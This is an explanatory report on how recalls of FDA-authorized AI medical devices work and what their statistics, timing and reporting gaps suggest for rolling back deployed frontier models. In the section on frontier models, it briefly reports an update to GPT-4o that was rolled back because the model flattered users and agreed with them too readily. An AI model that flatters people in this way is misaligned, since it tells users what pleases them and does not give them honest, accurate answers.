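# What recalls of AI medical devices teach about rolling back deployed frontier models

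## How medical device recalls and AI model withdrawals work

A medical device recall is the correction or removal of a marketed device that violates the law or endangers health. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls. It has authorized devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) since 1995, and manufacturers have recalled some of them. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no comparable recall system. Their developers have mostly decided for themselves when to withdraw a faulty version, although in June 2026 the US government forced two deployed models offline.

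### AI-enabled medical devices

FDA guidance defines an AI-enabled device as a medical device with at least one software function that uses AI. That function must itself meet the legal definition of a device, which leaves out much of the software in a hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded programs for administration, general wellness and patient records. Congress also excluded some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

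Researchers who study these devices usually start from FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorized devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put it at more than 1,600 in September. Most are radiology devices. FDA says the list is incomplete because the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, so the list can omit a device whose summary doesn't use those terms.

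Some devices consist of software alone. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which FDA cleared in August 2025, belongs to a type that FDA's *TPLC* database defines as triage and notification software, which analyses medical images and moves urgent cases up the queue for specialist review. It does not diagnose, and FDA has had to remind doctors of this limit in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter about programs that look for blockages in the brain's large vessels.

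Some AI medical devices combine software with hardware, so a recall may have nothing to do with the AI. Hyperfine's Swoop, for example, is a portable MRI scanner that uses deep learning to reconstruct its images, and a fault could lie in either the software or the hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 listed devices, of which 664 were standalone software and 239 combined software with hardware.

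None of this software closely resembles a chatbot. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, a procedure for moderate-risk products. The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on sale, the "predicate", and sends FDA a comparison of intended use, technology and test performance. If FDA finds the new device substantially equivalent, meaning at least as safe and effective as the predicate, the manufacturer may start selling it immediately. According to FDA's 2009 description of the process, it usually decided within 90 days and did not inspect the factory first. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that clearance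 also does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers enrol patients and follow them over time. Some faults will therefore show up only in ordinary use.

Industry has pressed for less review. In April 2026 FDA refused a petition to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review, citing, among other reasons, the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's log of device news, lists a Federal Register notice in September 2026 on exemptions for the same kinds of device.

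Clearance applies to the device as FDA reviewed it. A later change may need a new submission, unless FDA has agreed in advance to a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. This arrangement suits software poorly in some ways because software changes all the time, but it gives every cleared device a reference version that anyone can compare with the one in use.

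### What a recall involves

A medical device can be recalled without being sent back. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that violates the laws FDA administers, where the violation is serious enough for the agency to take legal action. A removal takes the device away from where it is used. A correction deals with the problem where the device is, and can consist of a repair, a new label, an inspection or closer monitoring of patients. FDA gives the on-site repair of an MRI machine as an example.

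A recalled device often stays in use. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a patient with a recalled artificial hip does not always need surgery, because removing the implant carries its own risks. Doctors and patients weigh those risks against the risk of leaving it in.

A software recall often consists of an update, a letter or both. One example is the recall of Neuroreader, a cloud-based program that measures brain structures on MRI images and compares a patient's measurements with a reference database. Its Danish maker, Brainreader, had distributed version 2.4 with a different database from the one FDA had cleared. In December 2020 Brainreader emailed its customers an urgent correction notice and announced an immediate upgrade to version 2.5, which in substance returned users to an earlier state by restoring the cleared database. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Neuroreader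 Medical Image Processing Software* (2021) lists 43 sites that had access. None of them had to send anything back.

Sometimes a recall does not change the software. The Zio AT heart monitor consists of a patch worn on the body, a wireless gateway and, as TechNation describes it, a deep-learning algorithm that analyses the heart signal. In September 2022 its maker, iRhythm, began a recall that consisted of a labeling update. Among other things, the new text told users about the device's existing limit of 100 transmissions per patch for symptomatic events and 500 for asymptomatic ones, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022), a copy of the FDA record.

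Many software changes fall outside the definition of a recall. An update that improves performance without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation is an enhancement, and manufacturers need not report it to FDA. Lee and colleagues so note that their recall count could not capture unlabeled software updates. FDA also excludes a "market withdrawal", in which a firm removes or corrects a product over a minor violation or no violation. For AI models, by contrast, "withdrawal" means the end of all access.

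FDA grades each recall after a health hazard evaluation, which considers how likely and how serious the harm is and who is most at risk. The grades run from Class I, the most serious, to Class III. FDA also sorts devices into Classes I to III by risk, but on that scale Class III is the riskiest. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, warns against confusing the two scales and gives the recall examples below.

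| Class | For a device | For a recall | Example of a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low risk | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart-pump catheters that pierced the wall of the left ventricle |
| II | Moderate risk | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Joint-replacement parts in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation |
| III | High risk | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiration date on the package |

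Most AI-enabled devices are Class II devices, but a recall of one can be Class I if the particular fault could kill someone.

GAO divides the US recall process into six stages:

1. Initiate: the manufacturer, or more rarely FDA, decides that a device needs correction or removal, and a recall strategy sets out whom to notify and how.
2. Conduct: the manufacturer notifies its customers, then fixes the devices or collects them.
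3. Classify: FDA evaluates the health hazard and assigns Class I, II or III.
4. Oversee: FDA reviews the manufacturer's progress reports and may check for itself that customers received the notice and followed it.
5. Complete: the manufacturer has corrected all the affected devices, or recovered as many as it reasonably can.
6. Terminate: FDA agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts, and closes the recall in writing.

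The stages can overlap. A manufacturer can act before FDA reviews its strategy, and if the recall reduces a risk to health, it has ten working days after starting to report it. A device may therefore be fixed before FDA announces how dangerous the fault was. FDA may not formally end the recall until much later. Brainreader announced its upgrade in December 2020, and FDA terminated the recall in August 2021.

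In the European Union, the counterpart of a recall is the field safety corrective action, which a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. EU law requires the manufacturer to explain the action to users in a field safety notice, and national regulators publish these notices on their websites. Ren and colleagues note that the notices cover problems ranging from labeling errors to malfunctioning algorithms. They assembled a usable set of notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries, some of them outside the EU.

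### How frontier models reach users, and how developers take them back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. A developer's control over the model after release depends largely on where those copies are.

Many developers host their models, keeping the weights on computers they own or rent. Users send requests over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products. The developer can therefore change the model for everyone at once. It can also change the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and it can change some of these without changing the weights.

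Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google resell some of the same models, including Anthropic's Claude models, to their business customers. Access then also depends on the cloud company's systems and contracts, so a developer that wants to end it everywhere needs the reseller to act too.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Users can run their copies on their own machines, modify them, pass them on, and remove safeguards through further training. Deleting the download page does not delete those copies. FDA advises device makers to keep distribution records so that they can locate a product during a recall, but a developer of open weights has no equivalent list of who holds copies.

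A developer that controls access to a model can respond to a fault in several ways without repairing the model. One is restriction, which keeps the model in service but with fewer users, functions or permitted uses. In February 2024, after Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, the company turned off its ability to generate images of people and left the rest of the chatbot running.

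A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People could keep using ChatGPT while the older version handled their requests as the fallback model.

Withdrawal removes all access to a model, either temporarily or permanently. The main example so far is from June 2026, when a US government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

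Restriction and rollback look like what FDA calls corrections, while withdrawal is closer to a removal. The match is loose because FDA separates the two categories by where the physical work happens, and a hosted model never leaves the data center. The Neuroreader recall is probably the nearest device equivalent of a rollback. However, Brainreader could return to a version that a regulator had already reviewed, whereas an AI developer chooses for itself which version to restore, and that version may have its own faults.

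### What the comparison has to answer

Regulators learn of possible faults in medical devices partly through adverse event reports, which describe a death, injury or malfunction that may involve a device but do not establish the cause. Manufacturers and hospitals must file these reports. It is unclear who notices and reports faults in an AI model, whose users number in the millions and may not recognise a bad answer.

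The grounds for action also differ. A health hazard evaluation is an assessment of the harm a known fault could do to identifiable groups of patients. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose or set of users, and some of the harms that worry governments most, such as help with a cyberattack, may not have happened when the decision to withdraw the model has to be made.

A process for withdrawing AI models has to establish who can order a withdrawal that the developer does not want. For medical devices, the FDA has legal power to order recalls, though manufacturers almost always act first. The developer must also be able to carry out the order, which depends on resellers, on customers whose products rely on the model, on whether there is a usable fallback, and on whether copies of the weights have spread. Ending the withdrawal requires deciding what the developer must fix, what evidence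 would show that the fix works, and who can approve the model's return.

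## How often AI devices are recalled, how soon and why

Five studies published between April 2025 and June 2026 measured recalls of AI-enabled medical devices by matching FDA's list of these devices to the agency's public recall records. Only about 5% or 6% of the listed devices had been recalled by late 2024. The studies agree less about the causes, and none establishes how often the AI model itself caused the recall.

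### Five counts of the same devices

The count the press reported most comes from Lee and colleagues, who searched FDA's recall database in November 2024 for each of 950 devices. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, mainly to see what clinical evidence FDA's public summaries contain. They also found that 43 of the devices (4.8%) had been recalled. Ren and colleagues then reused this dataset and added adverse event reports and European safety notices. The 43 recalled devices are the same in both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

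In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) used an older, shorter list but searched for recalls as late as November 2024. They found 113 recalls of 40 devices. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) studied the causes of recalls, and counted recalls rather than recalled devices.

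| Study | Devices | Cut-off | Devices with a recall | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Recalls to November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Windecker and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | 903 | Devices to August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Devices to July 2023, recalls to November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Devices to March 2024 | – | 162 |

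The cut-off dates explain part of the spread, because a later search finds more recalls and an older list gives each device more time to be recalled, but they probably don't explain all of it. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Windecker and colleagues, from a list only 47 devices longer. The teams must have matched devices to recalls somewhat differently, and the matching is awkward because FDA has no separate code for AI-enabled devices. Chen and colleagues also left out the few devices that had reached the market by a route other than 510(k) clearance.

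The recall totals also differ because "recall" can refer to several things in FDA's records. One fault can lead to several recall numbers, and one recall number can cover several clearances. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall SIGNA Pioneer* (2024) lists one recall number and three 510(k) numbers for an MRI scanner. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so if all three clearances of such a scanner were on the AI list, they would count one recall number as three recalls.

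A few products also account for much of the total. Lin and colleagues identify devices only by letter, and their device J had 27 of the 113 recalls, almost a quarter. It seems to be a radiotherapy system, because the descriptions mention treatment courses and underestimated doses. Six devices had 67 recalls, while 25 of the 40 had only one. The number of recalled devices is therefore more useful than the number of recalls for judging how likely a device is to have problems.

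By that measure, AI-enabled devices do not look worse than others. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.1% of all devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reported 10.7% for an earlier period, and 16.1% for radiology, the specialty of most AI devices. The comparison favors AI devices because many of them are new and have had less time to be recalled, whereas half of the devices in the 2026 study had been on the market for more than 9.6 years. Even so, these figures do not support the claim in MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* that AI-enabled devices are recalled more often than traditional equipment.

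A recalled device often stays in use after a correction, so these percentages don't measure how many devices left the market. Windecker and colleagues nonetheless contrast recalled devices with those "available for clinical use", and Ren and colleagues describe recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market". The 4.8% is the share of devices for which a manufacturer took formal action, and most of those actions could have been the equivalent of a patch.

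### How soon the recalls came

Of the 182 recalls Lee and colleagues counted, 79 (43.4%) began within twelve months of the device's clearance. MedTech Dive correctly reported this as 43% of all recalls. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* added that this was about twice the "recall rate" of all devices authorized under similar rules, and TechTarget used similar wording. A recall rate normally means the share of devices recalled, so readers could mistakenly conclude that 43% of AI devices were recalled in their first year.

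About 3% of the devices were recalled in their first year. The 43.4% figure is the share of recalls that occurred in a device's first year, so it leaves out the roughly 890 devices that were never recalled. It also counts some devices more than once, because there were 79 first-year recalls but only 60 recalled devices.

Lee and colleagues also estimated recall-free survival, the share of devices that have not been recalled by a given time after clearance. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each device once. A device on the market for only eight months contributes eight months of observation and then drops out of the calculation, so the method can combine old devices with new ones. The last two columns below follow from their estimates by subtraction.

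| Time since clearance | No recall yet | At least one recall | Increase per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 93.5% | 6.5% | about 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 91.8% | 8.2% | about 0.9 points |

First recalls are most common in the first year. They are about half as common in the next two years, and the rate roughly halves again after that.

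This is better evidence of early trouble than the 43.4%, which is inflated because many of the devices were new. Any recall by November 2024 of a device cleared in January 2024 had to fall in its first year. FDA's list grew from 691 devices in July 2023 to 950 in August 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, so the sample contained many such devices. Older devices would show a smaller share of early recalls even if their faults appeared at the same ages. The comparison with all 510(k) devices, which Lee and colleagues drew from the study by Dubin and colleagues, is therefore less striking than it seems.

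The chart in the letter by Lee and colleagues has a bar for recalls that began before FDA cleared the device. The letter doesn't explain these recalls, but each may have covered several versions of a product, including one that FDA cleared only later.

Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days, or about 15 months, from authorization to recall. A quarter of the recalled devices were recalled within 263 days, and another quarter took about three years or longer. The median includes only recalled devices, so it will probably rise as the newer devices age. The recall date is when the manufacturer acted, which may be long after the fault first affected a patient.

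### Whether testing before sale prevents recalls

Little public evidence about AI-enabled devices is available when they go on sale. Windecker and colleagues found that the FDA summaries of 505 devices, 56% of the total, reported a clinical performance study. The summaries of another 218 said no study had been done, and those of the other 180 did not mention the subject. Only 41 of the 505 studies were described as prospective and 12 as randomized, and about half had no description of their design. Lin and colleagues, using an older list of devices, found only three whose summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival.

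Devices with less evidence have had more recalls. Ren and colleagues give the following rates and the split between standalone software and devices that include hardware.

| Group | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinical study not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
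| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics relates to the odds of an event. The odds of having had a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for comparable devices with validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, devices without reported validation were also roughly 2.8 times as likely to have had one. Their recalls were larger too, averaging about 12,200 units against 6,500 for validated devices.

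The paper suggests that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. It proposes that FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Expiring clearances fit the timing of the recalls well, because they would force a review after the period in which most faults seem to appear.

But the link between testing and recalls is much weaker in the analysis by Ren and colleagues, which used a Bayesian model of the time to recall with more than 30 candidate characteristics. Devices whose summaries did not mention a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that their estimated risk of recall at any given time was 39% higher than that of devices whose summaries did. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with a small reduction in risk, no effect,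 or a threefold increase. Ren and colleagues still treat this as one of their main findings, because they had decided to count any association with at least an 80% probability of pointing in one direction.

The estimated difference is small. For a typical North American radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it, the predicted chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one, and 5.4% if the summary does not say whether there was one. The three intervals overlap almost completely, with lower limits of about 1% and upper limits between 13% and 19%.

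Hardware probably explains some of the gap between the two analyses. It was the strongest factor in the Bayesian model, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). An MRI scanner with an AI feature has motors, coils and cables that can fail, and its manufacturer may get it cleared with engineering tests and no clinical study. If many of the devices without clinical studies are machines like this, they will have more recalls for reasons that a clinical study of the AI would not have revealed. Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware. The Bayesian model also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false findings in a small dataset, which may have hidden part of a real effect.

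A second result in the Lee letter has the same difficulty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, with an interval from 2.4 to 14.6. These companies made 53.2% of the devices and accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Healthcare Brew (2025) mistakenly presented these two percentages as the recall rates for public and private companies' devices. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the letter, told the publication that investors want to see new AI devices cleared every year, and the letter suggests that this pressure leads to hasty launches.

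That may be true, but large companies also sell more units, so more users could run into a fault, and they are more likely to have staff who know when a correction counts as a recall. Public companies' products made up 98.7% of the recalled units. Neither team adjusted for units sold or for how heavily hospitals used them, and Ren and colleagues did not include company type in their model. A small firm with a few dozen customers may have no recalls because its product is better or because it has had fewer chances to learn about its faults.

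Researchers have misread recall statistics on a closely related question before. Several older studies concluded that devices cleared through 510(k) were riskier than those that had gone through premarket approval, the stricter route that requires a clinical trial. One put the difference at more than eleven times. When Dubin and colleagues accounted for the number of devices and how long each had been on sale, they found instead that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. FDA requires trials for the most dangerous devices, such as pacemakers, and watches those devices more closely afterwards, so the higher hazard does not mean that trials cause recalls. The same reasoning applies to AI devices, where the decision to run a clinical study also depends on the kind of product.

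None of these studies counts software fixes that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and this omission could also distort the results. Manufacturers can fix software without leaving a record more easily than they can replace a faulty part in a scanner, so the low recall rate for standalone software, 2.1%, may partly reflect faults they corrected without a recall.

Better evidence before sale may still prevent recalls, and there are other good reasons to want it. The data are too sparse to show how much difference it makes, because a study with 43 or 60 recalled devices cannot separate the effect of testing from those of hardware, sales and company size, all of which tend to go together.

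### Whether the AI itself was at fault

FDA's recall records include a root cause, which the manufacturer determines and FDA reviews. Chen and colleagues compiled these for 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices:

- Software design: 68 recalls (42%)
- Still under investigation by the manufacturer: 37 (23%)
- Device design: 13 (8%)
- Process design: 11 (7%)
- Process control: 11 (7%)
- Changes to software, or poor control over those changes: 7 (4%)

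The remaining 15 recalls had other causes, such as labeling and unsuitable materials.

Software design and software changes together account for 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% of recalls among all 510(k) devices and 39% among other medical devices that depend on software. AI-enabled devices thus fail in much the same broad ways as other software-based devices.

Software design is a broad category, however, and would cover both a neural network that misses tumours and a database error that opens the wrong patient's scan. None of the root causes in FDA's data refers specifically to a trained model or its training data. Chen and colleagues write at length about algorithms that change as they learn from new data, but their figures cannot show whether such changes caused any recalls. They acknowledge that FDA's public databases lack detail about software faults and performance that drifts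 over time.

In these figures, far more device recalls stem from the original design than from software changes, whereas several well-known faults in AI chatbots followed an update. Device makers may change their software less often or test changes more carefully. A new version that needs its own clearance may also appear in the records as a new device, and a bad update that the manufacturer reversed without declaring a recall would not appear at all.

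Lin and colleagues attribute a larger share of recalls to software, 85 of 113 (75%). They classified the reasons given in the recall entries, while Chen and colleagues relied on the official root-cause codes, many of which were still pending. Without the 37 recalls under investigation, software's share in Chen and colleagues' study would be 60%. Lee and colleagues used a third scheme and classified 109 of their 182 recalls (60%) as diagnostic or measurement errors. This category describes the effect of a fault, which can come from hardware such as a worn sensor as well as from the AI.

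The short descriptions that Lin and colleagues give for each recalled device are the best available evidence on this question. In three of them, the result of the analysis was clearly wrong:

- Device T had low sensitivity, meaning that it missed too many of the cases it was supposed to find, and this could delay diagnosis and treatment.
- Device AF produced incorrect measurements.
- Device AH included video frames that it should have left out, which made its estimates incorrect.

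The problem with device T most resembles a fault in the trained model, although a badly chosen alarm threshold could have had the same effect. With device AH, the error may have been in the code that selected the frames, and the model may have worked properly on the wrong frames. The description of device AF is too brief to show whether the model was at fault.

Most of the other entries describe different problems. One device could bring up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. Another started too slowly. Several recalls involved hardware: a cracked probe handle, a faulty locking mechanism, and lubricating grease that showed up as dots or lines on images of the head. In two cases, the device's chemicals caused false results. The Neuroreader recall also belongs in this group because the wrong reference database gave users misleading comparisons, even if the software measured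 every brain correctly.

The algorithm's output was at fault in some recalls, but few can be traced to the model from the records. That small number doesn't show that the models are reliable. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, examined FDA's categories of standalone AI software. Ten of these categories, with 244 devices, had no recalls or adverse event reports. They include the programs that flag urgent scans and those that look for cancers and fractures. Of the 55 recalls the analysis found, 45 were in one category, radiotherapy planning software.

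Hardian Health argues that nobody is reporting the errors. A program with 95% accuracy will be wrong in one case out of twenty, and radiologists readily say that they have seen AI make mistakes. The consultancy did not survey radiologists, so its argument rests on plausibility. Still, while a scanner that will not start is obviously broken, a model can make many mistakes before anyone concludes that it is defective. A missed fracture looks like an ordinary negative result, and even a miss that someone discovers may fall within the error rate known when FDA cleared the device.

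Adverse event reports are more numerous than recalls, but they don't reliably show how often an algorithm was involved, because the person who files a report may not know. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 that involved products on FDA's AI list, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

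The surgical navigation system TruDi shows how hard it is to interpret such reports. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added machine learning after TruDi had been on the market for about three years. Until then, FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News. The increase is a good reason to investigate the AI, but sales may also have grown, and publicity may have prompted more reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* cautions that many reports do not necessarily mean a high risk.

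How people use a device can matter too. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of use-related problems, and based on this Ren and colleagues state that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls". Those reports came from adverse event databases and European safety notices, not from the recall entries, so a device could have a report of misuse and a recall for a broken cable. The finding does not show that misuse led to the recalls, but it is a reason to look more closely at how doctors use these products.

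### What carries over to frontier models

Of the findings about devices, the early concentration of faults is the most likely to hold for frontier models. Ordinary use exposes any complicated product to situations its developers did not test. A popular chatbot encounters more of these in a day than a hospital program does in years, so its faults may surface much sooner. The typical device recall came 15 months after authorization, by which time a developer may already have replaced a frontier model. Each major update also brings untested behaviour, so the risky early period starts again with every release. Monitoring and a working fallback model are therefore most valuable in the days after a release.

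Frontier models, like AI devices, are released on limited evidence. Developers usually run many tests, but no set of tests can represent all the uses of a general-purpose model. The device record does not show how many withdrawals better testing would prevent, so any such claim about frontier models needs other evidence.

Many device recalls arose from faults outside the AI model. A hosted frontier model also depends on other components, such as filters, the developer's instructions, tools and the software that routes requests to it. Restoring an earlier set of weights will not repair a broken filter, so developers need to find out which component failed before they choose a remedy, or be able to restore the whole system to an earlier state. If regulators keep a public register of AI model withdrawals, it should record whether the fault was in the weights, the safeguards or the surrounding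 software. FDA's recall records don't make this distinction, even after three decades of AI-enabled devices, so researchers have to guess from one-line descriptions.

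## Who finds device faults, and how long it takes

Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of the 3,934 device recalls that began in the United States in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or 96%, according to GAO. FDA identified it in another 145 (4%), and the remaining recall followed a formal FDA request. GAO did not separate devices that use AI from the rest.

The figures show who brought a problem to recall, not necessarily who noticed it first. GAO counts a recall as manufacturer-identified when the company identifies an issue with its device and then starts the recall itself. The company may have found the issue in its own tests or heard about it from a nurse or a patient's family. A doctor who notices that a monitor has missed an irregular heartbeat and complains to the company does not appear in the statistics. The 96% is therefore poor evidence that manufacturers are good at finding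 faults by themselves.

FDA finds faults mainly by inspecting manufacturers and reading reports of adverse events. In one example from GAO, an inspector visited the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients in 2023 and learned that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin, and that the company had not reported the burns to FDA as it should have. FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December.

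The other example is a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. FDA wrote to health care providers about it in 2022 after receiving adverse event reports, and the manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later. By then the company had been receiving complaints for about two years. It did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints. In both cases the fault had affected patients before FDA became involved, so even the 4% does not measure what the agency discovers on its own.

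FDA may also have become less able to find faults in AI. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that in early 2025 the agency lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a unit whose staff tried to "break" devices' AI models and checked whether their performance worsened over time. A spokesperson for the health department replied that FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

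### Adverse event reports and their gaps

FDA tracks faults in ordinary use mainly through MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database of adverse event reports. Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must file reports, while doctors and patients may file them voluntarily. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review between 2 million and 4 million reports a year.

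A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report once it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. User error can also make an event reportable, even if the device is not defective.

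The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of an event, however long ago it happened. If a doctor never suspects the device, the manufacturer may never hear about the event, without anyone missing a deadline. Many health workers who do suspect a device apparently don't report it either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which 45% of health professionals had come across a device-related adverse event but only 17% had ever reported one. The answers varied widely between surveys, so the gap between the two figures is only approximate.

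Manufacturers file more than 95% of the device adverse event reports that FDA receives, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* gives shares of about 0.5% for US health facilities and about 0.7% for voluntary reporters. FDA therefore usually reads a company's account of what a hospital or patient told the company, which has already judged whether the event was reportable.

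Many of these reports arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report.

| Time from manufacturer's awareness to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
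|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, said that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

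Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, although the limit is 30 days. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the problem lies more with particular companies than with the limit. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the least risky class. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

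Reports about AI devices also tend to be less complete than reports about medical devices generally. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 devices. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices generally, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The only two reports of deaths concerned the glucose monitor, and the reporter did not link the death to the device in either case.

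The reporting form suits AI poorly because it sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model that works less well for one group of patients, or deteriorates as the patients at a hospital change, may never produce an event that a user would recognise as a malfunction. Noticing the problem requires comparing results across many patients, which an individual doctor can rarely do.

The recalls of AI devices partly support this. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching entry in either the US adverse event reports or the European safety notices, and only 14 had a matching US report. The researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed reports filed under other names, and some of the matching reports may have arrived after the recall. Even so, anyone watching the public databases would probably have had no warning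 of about half of these recalls. The manufacturers presumably learned of those faults from private complaints or their own checks.

### Dividing up the delay

The time between the start of a fault and its official grading falls into four intervals:

1. Fault to first signal: the device is already failing, but the manufacturer has no sign of it.
2. Signal to decision: the manufacturer has a complaint, a report or a test result that points to the fault, but has not yet decided to correct or remove the device.
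3. Decision to notice: the manufacturer prepares the recall and contacts the people affected.
4. Notice to classification: FDA evaluates the hazard and assigns Class I, II or III.

Official statistics mostly cover the end of this sequence. According to GAO, FDA took an average of 45 business days to classify a Class I recall in fiscal 2020 and 32 in fiscal 2024, counting from the day the manufacturer started the recall. An internal FDA dashboard also tracks how long it takes to classify, check and close recalls. Everhart and colleagues started their count earlier, when the manufacturer learned of an event, but they measured the time until it was reported to FDA, not until the manufacturer decided on a recall. FDA's recall records have a standard entry for the date the manufacturer acted, but none for when the fault began or when the manufacturer first heard of it.

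The fourth interval probably matters least to patients, if their doctors have already received the notice. A grade can still help a hospital decide which of many notices to deal with first. The earlier intervals are more dangerous because people keep relying on a faulty device without knowing it. But researchers usually have to reconstruct those intervals from inspection reports and company statements. Philips and iRhythm, which both make heart monitors, left enough of a public record for researchers to try.

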